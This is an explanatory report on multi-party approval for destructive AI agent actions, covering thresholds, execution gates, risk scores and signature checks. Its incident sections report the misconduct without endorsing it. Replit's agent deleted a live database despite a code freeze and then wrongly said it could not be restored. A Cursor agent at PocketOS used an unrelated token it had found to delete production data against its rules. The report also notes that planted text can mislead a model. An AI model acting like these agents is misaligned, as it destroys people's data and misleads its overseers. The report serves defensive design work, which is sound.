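# Multi-party approval for high-risk AI agent actions

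## What multi-party approval is

Multi-party approval is a rule that an action may run only after a set number of distinct reviewers have approved it. Banks use such rules for large payments, and armed forces use them for nuclear weapons. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools that change things outside itself, for example to restart a server, open a firewall or erase a disk. Companies have recently begun giving agents system administrator permissions, and several designers have proposed multi-party approval for those agents' actions. Minor actions, such as restarting a print server, do not need it. The rule suits actions that do serious harm when they are wrong or that nobody can undo, and deleting records is often both.

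### A full disk and 90 days of logs

Suppose a company has an operations agent to look after its servers. The disk that holds the access logs, which show which account opened which file and when, is almost full. The agent looks for large, old files and proposes to delete 90 days of logs, including entries for its own account. That would free enough space, and nobody has opened those logs for weeks. But the agent doesn't know that the company is investigating a leak of customer records, and some of those logs would show who took the data.

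The initiator is the agent or person that proposes the action, in this case the agent, and it may not count among its own approvers. The company's policy lists three eligible reviewers (the engineer who runs the storage, a security analyst and the records officer) and requires approvals from two of them. This threshold is usually written 2-of-3, or k-of-n in general. A set of approvals that meets the threshold and the policy's other conditions is a quorum. The command then goes to an execution gate, a component outside the agent's reach that runs an action only if its approvals are valid. An audit log is a record of who or what did which action and when, kept for later checking. The access logs in the example are an audit log, so deleting them would also destroy part of the evidence about what the agent has been doing.

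*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) is the most detailed written version of such a rule for agents. It is a working document from the company EMILIA Protocol and has no standing as an internet standard. It requires k different people, none of them the initiator, to sign the same exact action, by default within 15 minutes of the first signature. An incomplete set of signatures authorises nothing, and any doubt about a signature or the policy counts as a refusal. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) instead uses AI models as approvers, each with a role such as security auditor or database administrator and with no power to change anything.

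It is not always obvious who initiated an action. If the storage engineer tells the agent to clear the disk and then approves the agent's request, only one person has judged whether the disk should be cleared. A policy that bars only the agent from approving would allow this, so the policy should also bar whoever gave the agent the task.

### What one approver leaves exposed

If the company required only the storage engineer's approval, an honest mistake, a stolen account, pressure from a superior, or an engineer with a personal interest in getting rid of the logs could put them at risk.

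He and Yu describe a mistake very similar to the one in the example. In their invented scenario, a database agent has to keep disk use below 80 per cent and finds the backup volume at 95 per cent. It assumes that a folder named "active" holds backups still in progress and deletes the contents, which are the database's only active restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so it passes ordinary access checks. An engineer who skims the request could misread the folder name in the same way.

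Something similar may have happened at Amazon in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment, taking a customer-facing system down for 13 hours. According to the report, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. Amazon disputes the story. It blames a misconfigured role, and says that any tool or manual action could have caused the same fault and that only one cost-tracking service in one region was affected. Fortune (2026) adds that internal documents for a later meeting at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before the meeting. In both the Financial Times's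 account and Amazon's, one engineer's permissions were enough to allow a destructive change. By default, Kiro asks its user before it acts, which amounts to one approver. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers depend on.

A second approver helps catch honest mistakes to the extent that they know or check something the first did not. The security analyst, for example, may have heard about the leak. If both reviewers see only the line "delete old logs to free disk space", the second will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

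Someone who steals an account does not need to persuade anyone. In March 2026 attackers broke into the medical technology firm Stryker and claimed to have wiped nearly 80,000 devices using the ordinary wipe command in Microsoft's device management service. A week later CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to require approval from a second administrative account for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. Under that rule, one stolen password is not enough to carry out such an action.

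That advice relies on separate accounts, but one person can control several. McMurry (2026), writing on a security vendor's blog, objects that an attacker with the highest administrator rights can create a second account, make it an approver and use it to approve their own request. The vendor has products to sell, but the case itself gives this objection some support. A BleepingComputer report, reproduced by Fixed Intel, cites a source who says the attackers compromised an existing account, then created a new top-level administrator account and worked from it. Schrock concedes the same gap, since one person who controls several enrolled identities can fill several places in a quorum. A second approver therefore protects against a stolen account only if that account cannot change the list of approvers.

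Pressure from a superior is harder to document. For example, a head of operations who wants the servers running by morning might tell the storage engineer to stop objecting and approve. If a second approver is required, the manager has to pressure two people. This offers some protection if the second approver works for somebody else, but very little if both report to the same manager. Schrock claims only that coercing one approver is not enough to release an action, and accepts that coercing the whole quorum is.

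The personal interest may belong to the reviewer or to the person behind the request. When a contractor named Muneeb Akhter and his twin brother Sohaib were dismissed, their employer cut off Sohaib's access but forgot Muneeb's. The US Department of Justice has described an indictment alleging that Muneeb then deleted about 96 databases of US government information in February 2025, and that about a minute after deleting one of them he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The department reports that he pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. He has since tried to withdraw the plea, according to Sims in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. If deletion had required approval from a colleague still on the staff, Muneeb's working login would probably not have been enough.

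A second approver protects against someone's personal interest only if the approver does not share it. In the same case, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy, and if an employer had made the two brothers each other's approvers, the rule would not have stopped them.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the general argument for multi-party approval in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that a lock that needs two keys is sturdier than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to compromise what the lock protects. They credit the observation to R. Needham in 1973, in a passage Shostack reprints in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. Two people can still make the same mistake or plot together. The usual reply to the worry about plotting, given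 in the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, is that malicious collusion between two authorised people is much less likely than misconduct by one. That is a reasonable assumption about colleagues who barely know each other, but it failed badly in the case of the Akhter brothers.

### Four eyes, separated duties and dual authorization

Writers on the subject use three older terms for neighbouring ideas, and the differences matter once an agent takes one of the places.

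In business and finance, the four-eyes principle requires a second person to confirm what the first has prepared. Banks also call it maker–checker, after the employee who enters a transaction and the one who confirms it.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. It comes from accounting, where the person who approves a payment should not also keep the books. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* lists it among the "management controls" of businessmen and accountants, and describes it as trusting two people only when they act together. The parts of the task need not be approvals. For example, the security catalogue of the US standards institute NIST, as presented in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, says that staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions. For the full disk,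 this could mean letting the agent move logs to other storage but allowing only a separate records team to erase them.

NIST's catalogue uses the term "dual authorization" for requiring two authorised people to approve an operation. The entry, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, also calls this "two-person control" and gives insider threats as the reason for it. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people are less likely to collude. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second approval when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. A separate entry, in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, applies the rule to moving or deleting audit information, which is what the agent proposes to do.

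Under the four-eyes principle, the person who makes the request (the maker) counts as one of the two people required. If an agent takes the maker's place, only one human looks at the request, although the organisation can still say it follows the principle. Dual authorization requires approval from two people, but the entry does not make clear whether the requester can be one of them. Multi-party approval does not count the requester, so a threshold of two always means two reviewers besides the agent.

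### What the reviewers have to agree on

"Consensus" among reviewers can mean several rules, and they give different results for the same deletion. Unanimity requires all three reviewers to approve, so a single refusal prevents the logs from being deleted, but a single absent reviewer also blocks the deletion, even when it would be harmless. A majority rule requires more than half to approve, and the policy has to specify who is counted. If it counts only reviewers who respond, one person may be enough to approve a deletion at three in the morning.

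A fixed number avoids that ambiguity. ShoreGuard's *Approval Workflows (Quorum)*, the guide to a small open-source tool for confining agents, describes a list of eligible voters and a required number of votes, which must be at least two for the workflow to be meaningful. The company in the example uses a 2-of-3 rule of this type, but the storage engineer and the security analyst can provide the two required votes without knowing about the investigation, while the records officer, who does know, is asleep.

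Some schemes therefore combine an approval threshold with a veto. In He and Yu's design, the reviewers' weighted votes must pass a threshold, and certain roles can block the action whatever the total. A veto would let the records officer stop the deletion, provided that the gate waits for an answer. If silence counts as consent, an officer who is asleep cannot use the veto, and the company would do better to make that officer's approval compulsory. In Schrock's draft, a reviewer's signed refusal is permanent, but the organisation relying on the quorum decides how much one refusal counts against the others' approvals.

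These rules differ from what computer scientists usually mean by consensus. Consensus protocols such as Paxos, Raft and PBFT keep several copies of the same data identical even when some of the machines fail. The machines agree on the order of commands, and each carries them out in that order. The protocols don't check whether a command is a good idea, and He and Yu point out that they will copy a harmful deletion to every machine. If the company keeps its access logs on three synchronised servers, it can lose a server without losing a log entry, but one authorised command can delete all 90 days of logs from all three within seconds.

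The mathematics does not carry over to reviewers either. PBFT is one of a family of protocols that tolerate machines behaving arbitrarily, even maliciously. The standard result for these protocols is that N machines can withstand f faulty ones if N is at least 3f + 1, so four machines can withstand one faulty machine. This assumes that one machine's failure does not make another's more likely. *Schneider on Security* calls the assumption reasonable for physically separate machines with little traffic between them, but warns that an attack that works on one copy would probably work on the others. For AI reviewers, He and Yu make the corresponding point that models from the same family can misjudge the same request in the same way. People who rely on the same summary also make these shared mistakes, which are called correlated errors.

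### Two questions about any such rule

Multi-party approval first requires that the organisation can enforce the rule. If the operations agent holds a password that lets it erase the disk directly, the three reviewers are only giving advice. An audit log does not solve this problem, because by the time it alerts anyone the data is gone, as He and Yu observe of deleted backups, and in this case the log would be erased too.

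Multi-party approval also depends on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers can approve an action that they should have refused (a wrong approval) or refuse one that they should have approved (a wrong refusal). A wrong approval loses the investigators' evidence, while a wrong refusal leaves the company with a full disk and perhaps a stopped service. Schrock notes that a valid signature proves neither understanding nor free consent, and that extra approvers who sign without reading can make matters worse, since each may feel that the decision rests with somebody else. The gate and the reviewers' judgement can fail independently. Even a flawless gate will let the agent delete the logs if two people approve the request without reading it, and a careful refusal from all three reviewers won't protect the logs if the agent can reach the disk by another route.

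## Which agent actions go to a group of reviewers

A company has to decide which agent actions need a group's attention. If it sent every command to three reviewers, the agent would get little done, and the reviewers would soon approve requests without reading them. Most schemes sort actions into tiers by how much damage a wrong approval could do.

### The usual tiers

The lowest tier contains actions that the agent may run on its own, such as reading a log or checking free disk space. Actions in the next tier need one approver, and those in the tier above that need several. The highest tier contains actions that the agent may never take, no matter who approves them.

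AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud business for companies that build agents, gives a baseline for the first three tiers. Operations that only read data need no approval, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders need "stricter approval", which can mean several reviewers, but also a single reviewer or approval through a separate channel from the one the agent uses.

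The "never" tier needs no reviewers, because a simple program can enforce it. He and Yu wrote fixed rules of this kind to compare with their AI reviewers. The rules block actions such as deleting a storage volume that has no backup tag, dropping a database table when the request names no backup, and opening administrative ports to the public internet. In a test on invented scenarios, these rules alone let through 34.7 per cent of the unsafe changes. They check only the fields of a command, so they can't detect whether the backup it names is usable. Outright bans therefore suit actions that are wrong in almost any circumstances. They don't suit deleting old logs, which many companies do routinely and for good reasons, because whether a particular deletion is safe depends on facts that a fixed rule can't check.

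A ban can also be temporary. In He and Yu's design, the execution gate blocks every change during an administrative freeze, however many reviewers have approved it.

Some actions fall between the lowest two tiers because a reviewer can approve a pattern once and let later actions that match it run without review. AWS accepts this for routine work but warns that the reviewer is then judging the actions in advance. It advises against blanket approvals and recommends tying each approval to a specific command, form of input or resource. Riskier operations should be excluded or reconfirmed by a person at intervals. In the full-disk example, permission to "clear the temporary folder every night" would be reasonable, but permission to "delete old files when space runs low" would have let the agent delete the access logs.

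### What moves an action up a tier

Reversibility usually matters most, because an agent can restart a server it stopped by mistake but can't recover the only copy of a file it erased. The number of systems affected, which engineers call the blast radius, also matters, because a bad setting that is a nuisance on one machine can close the business for a day if it is applied to every machine. Actions that need administrator rights also deserve more care, since those rights often let a small mistake do a lot of harm.

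Data sensitivity is a separate concern from data loss. If an agent sends customers' medical records to the wrong address, the company still has every record, but the harm is done. The last property is uncertainty about the facts. A request based on incomplete information deserves a second look even when the action seems minor. The operations agent, for example, doesn't know about the leak investigation.

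AWS would add signals about the request, such as how often similar requests arrive, the time of day, where it comes from and whether anything odd has happened recently. A deletion during a scheduled monthly clean-up is less worrying than the tenth deletion in an hour at 3 a.m.

AWS argues that a language model should not decide which actions need group review if it reads the same untrusted material that the request is based on, because an attacker could plant text there to mislead the model into rating a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS recommends using fixed rules to decide, with a model's opinion as an optional input that the rules check again. An agent could also misclassify an action by mistake. If the operations agent could label its own deletion "routine housekeeping", the storage engineer and the security analyst might never see it.

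### A formula for the score

He and Yu combine the five properties into a consequence score, R, which runs from 0 to 1. The calculation has two steps:

base risk = max(B × P, γ × I, λ × Data)

R = 1 − (1 − base risk) × (1 − η × U)

The table gives the meaning of each symbol, with illustrative values for the deletion of the 90 days of access logs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Log deletion |
|---|---|---|
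| B | Blast radius: how much of the infrastructure the action affects | 0.2 |
| P | Privilege: how much administrative authority the action needs | 0.5 |
| I | Irreversibility: 0 for a harmless change of settings, 1 for erasing files or databases | 1 |
| Data | Sensitivity of the data that the action touches | 0.6 |
| U | Uncertainty: higher when the agent's evidence is thin, out of date or incomplete | 0.5 |
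| γ (gamma) | Weight given to irreversibility | 0.9 |
| λ (lambda) | Weight given to data sensitivity | 0.8 |
| η (eta) | Weight given to uncertainty | 0.4 |

The first step is to take the largest of three numbers as the base risk. Blast radius times privilege is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is low because the deletion affects one disk and needs only moderate rights. Weighted irreversibility is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and weighted sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The base risk is therefore 0.9.

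The second step adds the uncertainty. Here 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so R = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. In He and Yu's prototype, the score determines whether two, four or seven AI reviewers examine a request. A company with human reviewers could use the same score to choose between its own review tiers.

He and Yu take the maximum because they think the worst exposure determines the risk, and in an average a low value for one property can cancel out a high value for another. The average of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.48 is about 0.49, and after the second step the log deletion would score only 0.59. It would look like a moderate risk because it affects a single disk, even though investigators need what was on that disk.

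He and Yu give raw file deletion an irreversibility of 1, so under the same weights, erasing one worthless temporary file also gets a base risk of 0.9. The small blast radius doesn't lower the score, because the formula uses only the largest term. Applied literally, the formula would send every file deletion to the largest group of reviewers, who would see so many harmless requests that they might stop reading them. A company could avoid this by exempting folders that hold nothing of value, or by giving a deletion a high irreversibility score only when no other copy exists.

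The second step treats the base risk and the weighted uncertainty as the chances of two independent mishaps and calculates the chance that at least one happens. Uncertainty can therefore only raise the score R, and it raises it most for actions with a low base risk. Suppose restarting a print server has a base risk of 0.01. It scores 0.21 when U is 0.5 and 0.41 when U is 1. For the log deletion, removing all the uncertainty would lower R only from 0.92 to 0.90.

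U is also the hardest of the five properties to score. In He and Yu's design, it rises when the agent's evidence is short, stale or missing measurements. But the operations agent could supply fresh disk readings, the age of each file and the date someone last opened it. That evidence would look complete, so U might be close to zero even though the one fact that matters is missing.

Whoever runs the system also chooses the weights γ, λ and η, for which He and Yu give no values. If the company set γ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the base risk of the log deletion would fall to 0.5 and its score to 0.60. In their discussion of costs, He and Yu use a score above 0.6 to identify the actions with the most serious consequences, so this change alone would move the deletion from far above their threshold to exactly on it. The score is still useful because similar requests get similar treatment and an auditor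 can see why a request went to one reviewer or to several, but it is not a measured probability of harm.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. On his ninth day of using it, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business site SaaStr, found that it had deleted a live company database. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

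Lemkin had put the project under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and the agent had instructions to make no more changes without explicit permission. These instructions required one person's approval, but nothing outside the agent enforced them. SaaStr also complains that Replit had no planning-only mode at the time, so users couldn't discuss ideas with the agent without putting live software at risk.

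The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that users can restore a whole project from backup with one click, and suggests that Lemkin should have read the manual. According to TechTarget, Masad's explanation was that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents.

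Replit's remedies mostly prevented the agent from taking dangerous actions. Fortune (2025) lists automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode. With separate databases, an agent's mistake during development should damage only test data, and nobody has to approve each step.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Kiro outage is the clearest of these cases for requiring a second approver. The agent reportedly deleted and recreated a live environment without the usual approval from a second person, though Amazon disputes much of the story. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer.

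In its reply, Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

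The two accounts may describe the same failure, since a role with too many permissions could let an engineer act without the second approval that the company normally requires. Neither the Financial Times nor Amazon mentions lost data, so the 13-hour recovery seems to have involved only restoring the service. The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false".

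The Stack points out that when Amazon announced its "mandatory peer review for production access", it did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The rule as worded also requires approval for access, which is different from approval for an action. If a colleague approves an engineer's access to the live system, and the engineer's agent later decides to delete part of it, the colleague has not reviewed the deletion.

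A dispute over a second rule followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website, one lasting nearly six hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

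*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report on internal documents in which Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. That suggests some extra checking but doesn't show whether a sign-off rule exists. Even if the Financial Times is right, the rule requires only one approver besides the engineer who makes the change, which satisfies the four-eyes principle but not multi-party approval with a threshold of two.

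### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its live database was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across a login credential that didn't match.

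The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage internet domain names, but the token also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds. As far as Crane could tell, the command also deleted the volume's backups.

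Nobody had approved the deletion or been asked to. Crane says that both Cursor's rules and the project's own rules prohibited such actions, and he argues that such rules are only advice to a model. He wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message. Railway's API carried out any deletion request that had a valid token, without requiring confirmation.

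In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab makes the same point and adds that a user who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. A deletion made through the API could not be undone. A risk score for "deleting a volume" would therefore have needed two values for irreversibility, one for each route.

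Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping his customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a message that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says that the backups had only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that Railway's set-up process made it too easy to create a powerful one.

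Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours on both routes. The delay makes deletions easier to reverse without requiring a reviewer for harmless ones, but it only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the loss, and his customers would almost certainly have noticed it too, because people were arriving to collect cars and there was no record of their bookings. In the full-disk example, nobody has opened the access logs for weeks, so 48 hours could easily pass before anyone noticed they were missing.

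The Replit and PocketOS incidents are better evidence for an execution gate than for requiring several approvers, because neither company had even one approval step that the agent could not bypass. A single person who saw a request to delete the live database would very probably have refused it. The incidents also show how unreliable first judgements about recovery can be. Replit's agent asserted that the data was gone, and Crane had good reason to think he had lost three months of data. A company that scores irreversibility should base the score on a restore it has tried, not on the agent's assessment.

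### What guidance and law require

Published guidance for agents firmly recommends asking a human before a dangerous action, but is much less firm about asking more than one. AWS puts data deletion in its strictest tier but lets each company decide, through its risk policy, whether to require one reviewer or several. A company could let the storage engineer alone approve the deletion of the access logs and still be following the advice. AWS also recommends that companies regularly check for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjust their tiers, which could mean removing approvals as well as adding them.

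OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, similarly recommends human approval. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", meaning that a system can do more than it should. One of the remedies is for a human to approve high-impact actions before the system takes them, but OWASP does not ask for a second human. NIST's dual authorization controls require two people, but they are general security controls, and an organisation has to work out how they apply when an agent makes the request.

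Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires review by at least two people, but only for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person from a distance by, for example, comparing a face in a crowd with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

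Suppose a stadium uses an agent that matches faces at the gate against a list of banned supporters and can lock the turnstile. Two people would have to confirm that the man at the gate is the man on the list before the agent could act on the match. The article does not require them to agree that he should be locked out. In that respect it requires less than multi-party approval, in which reviewers approve the action itself.

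The Act is also less strict about who can carry out the two checks. Under its introductory recitals, the two people can come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them can be the person operating the system. Under the definition of multi-party approval, an operator who started the search would be the initiator and could not be an approver. The recitals add that it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically, so that the rule does not cause needless delay.

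The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception could remove the second check in some of the settings where a false match can do a person the most harm.

The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The new date for remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027.

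## How an approval is collected and enforced

When a company requires several reviewers for an action, its software has to show each of them the same action, collect their answers and make sure that no other action runs in its place. Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft (latest revision 04, 6 September 2026) describes these steps in detail. The draft is one company's individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body that has not endorsed it, and it expires in March 2027 unless Schrock renews it.

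### From proposal to execution

In the full-disk example, the agent first has to turn its plan into an exact action, such as a delete command that names the disk and lists 90 files. Software then computes a hash of the command, a short string that identifies that exact text. Changing one character of the command changes the hash, so the agent can't get approval for 90 files and then add another.

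The hash protects only what the text spells out. If the command is "delete everything in the old-logs folder", the hash stays the same even if the folder's contents change, so any file added after the vote will be deleted too. A request to delete files permanently should therefore list each file.

Next, the software looks up the policy for this kind of action. In Schrock's format, a policy is a short file with a handful of fields. For the access logs, it might contain these values:

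| Field | Meaning | Value for the log deletion |
|---|---|---|
| mode | Whether the order of the reviewers matters | threshold (it doesn't) |
| required | The number of approvals, k | 2 |
| approvers | The eligible people, each with a role | storage engineer, security analyst, records officer |
| distinct_humans | Whether each approval must come from a different person | true |
| window_sec | The longest allowed gap between the first approval and any later one | 900 seconds |

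Each reviewer then receives a separate signing request. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the companion draft on single approvals, specifies that the text signed by the reviewer's key includes the hash of the action, a reference to the policy, a number that is never reused, the intended recipient and the period in which the approval is valid. The key stays on the reviewer's device, which checks that the reviewer is present, for example with a PIN or a fingerprint, before it signs. A reviewer can also sign a refusal. There is no way to sign for a group, so each approval requires its own presence check and signature.

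The signature also covers a hash of the policy, so if the company raises its requirement from two approvals to three, signatures from before the change no longer count. The gate must fetch the policy from a source it already trusts. If it accepted whatever policy came with the signatures, an attacker could attach one that requires a single approval and supply that approval.

The software that collects the signatures checks each one on arrival and rejects any that break the rules. The gate then repeats every check on the complete set, because the collecting software may be faulty or under an attacker's control. If the set passes, the gate runs the command and marks the approval as used so that the agent can't present it again. Many systems reuse log file names as they rotate logs, so running the command again a few months later could delete different logs with the same names.

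### What the gate checks

EP-QUORUM's gate blocks the action if any of its checks fails. Most of the checks prevent a specific way of faking an approval or using it beyond what the approvers agreed to.

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The policy is complete and readable | Treating a garbled or empty policy as permission |
| Every signature is valid | Forging an approval, or altering it after the reviewer has signed |
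| Every signature covers this action | Counting a vote to clear temporary files as a vote to delete logs |
| Every signer is on the list, in the listed role | Filling a place with a genuine employee who has no responsibility for the records |
| The signers are different people, and none is the initiator | Voting twice, or approving one's own request |
| The signers use different keys | Enrolling one device under two names |
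| There are enough approvals | Acting on a partial set |
| The signers match the policy's order, where it sets one | Skipping a reviewer whose approval should come first |
| The approvals fall within the time window | Holding one approval in reserve until a chance comes to steal another |

A single invalid signature fails the whole set, even when there are enough valid ones without it. On its own, this rule would let a saboteur block a legitimate action by adding a forged approval. The check on arrival reduces this risk by keeping the forgery out of the set.

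The gate checks for both different people and different keys because it can't identify people directly. It can only compare the names and keys in the company's directory. If the storage engineer enrolled one phone under both their own name and a deputy's, approvals under the two names would pass the check for different people but fail the check for different keys. With two phones, the engineer would pass both checks, so the gate still depends on whoever controls enrolment. A policy can turn off the check for different people, but not the one for different keys. The draft ties its ban on the initiator's vote to the same setting, which a company has no good reason to turn off for destructive actions.

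The time window limits how long an attacker with one approval has to steal another. The window opens only with the first signature, so a request can wait all morning without a vote. The gate compares the times written in the approvals, which someone could backdate, so it needs a trustworthy clock of its own to decide whether an approval has expired.

### Threshold mode and ordered mode

In threshold mode, any two of the three listed reviewers can approve the log deletion, in any order. In ordered mode, reviewers must sign in the order listed, starting from the top, so a 2-of-3 policy requires the first two people and the third can only add an extra signature. A company could use ordered mode to make the records officer's approval compulsory by listing that officer first, but this mode doesn't let anyone stand in for either of the first two reviewers.

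The basic ordered mode checks positions on the list and the times stated in the approvals, but it can't show who really signed first. Up to revision 03, the draft offered a stronger version that was supposed to prove the signing order. Each reviewer signed a text that contained a hash of the previous reviewer's text, so the approvals formed a chain.

The chain had a flaw, because the hash covered the text the previous reviewer was going to sign and left out the signature itself. Whoever prepared the request could write all the texts in advance, collect the signatures in reverse and then present them in the right order. Every check would pass. Schrock withdrew the claim in revision 04 and replaced the link with a hash of the complete previous approval:

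link(Sᵢ) = SHA-256(D ‖ Sᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is reviewer i's full approval, including the signature, in a standard format. D is a fixed label that marks what the hash is for, ‖ means joining two pieces end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The next reviewer signs a text that contains link(Sᵢ). Nobody can prepare that text in advance, because nobody can know reviewer i's signature before reviewer i makes it. If reviewer i signs again and produces a different valid signature, the link changes and the next reviewer has to sign again too.

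This holds as long as attackers can't forge signatures or find two approvals with the same hash. It shows that one approval depended on another, but not the clock time of either or whether the second reviewer looked at the first one's decision. Schrock doesn't claim a formal proof of the new design. Three checking programs, in JavaScript, Python and Go, have to agree on a shared set of test cases, but the same team maintains all three in one repository, so they could all contain the same misunderstanding. Because the earlier error lasted until revision 03, an outside review of the new design would be useful.

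The order of approvals hardly matters for many actions, but it would matter for the logs if the security analyst approved deletions assuming the records officer had already checked for investigations.

### What a valid quorum leaves unproved

A valid quorum shows that enough listed keys signed this action under this policy. It can't show that the reviewers understood the action, consented freely, saw a truthful description of it, or decided independently. Two reviewers who collude produce the same signatures as two careful ones. The signatures do attach a name to each approval, which may deter collusion and will help an investigator afterwards.

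Schrock describes a quorum as evidence of approval and leaves the organisation that operates the gate to decide whether the action should run now. That organisation may have other reasons to refuse, such as a freeze on all changes. The company also needs a record from the gate or the storage system to prove that the action ran, because the signatures don't prove it.

Some organisations split a password or cryptographic key into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it. Schrock warns against presenting this as the same kind of control. Rebuilding the key shows that enough shares came together, but not that k people reviewed a particular deletion. Unless the system destroys the rebuilt key after use, whoever has it can use it for other actions.

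### Why "ask first" is weaker than a gate

The agents in the Replit and PocketOS incidents had instructions not to do what they did. An instruction such as "ask before you delete anything" is text the model considers along with the task, the files it has read and any messages from its tools. The model may misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long job, and an attacker may plant text that appears to cancel it.

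The gate holds the credentials, so an agent that misreads its instructions can request a deletion but cannot carry it out. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that a system should decide whether to permit an action when the agent calls a tool, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start and trusting it from then on. They note that the agent that chooses an action can be separate from the software that holds the credentials. They also name enforcement at the moment of the call as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

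A company can also leave the credential with the agent and have the service that carries out the action require approval as well. *How Multi-party approval works* describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this. A requester must already have permission for an operation before the approval process can start, and the operation waits until the reviewers have voted. If they approve it, AWS runs it with the requester's permissions, provided the requester still has them.

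Both designs fail if the agent can find another route to the action. If the gate holds the credentials, the agent can bypass it with a single forgotten token, as happened at PocketOS. If the service checks for approval, only the operations and interfaces it covers are protected.

Some of these controls need no reviewers. According to AWS's news feed *Relevant News for N. Virginia*, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore became generally available in March 2026 and "operates outside your agent code". Security staff use it to set which tools an agent may call and what inputs it may send, without changing the agent.

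### What deployed products cover

AWS's multi-party approval comes closest to the definition in this report. According to AWS's *Create an approval team*, a team must have at least three approvers and require at least two approvals. A team can have at most 20 people, according to an AWS support article.

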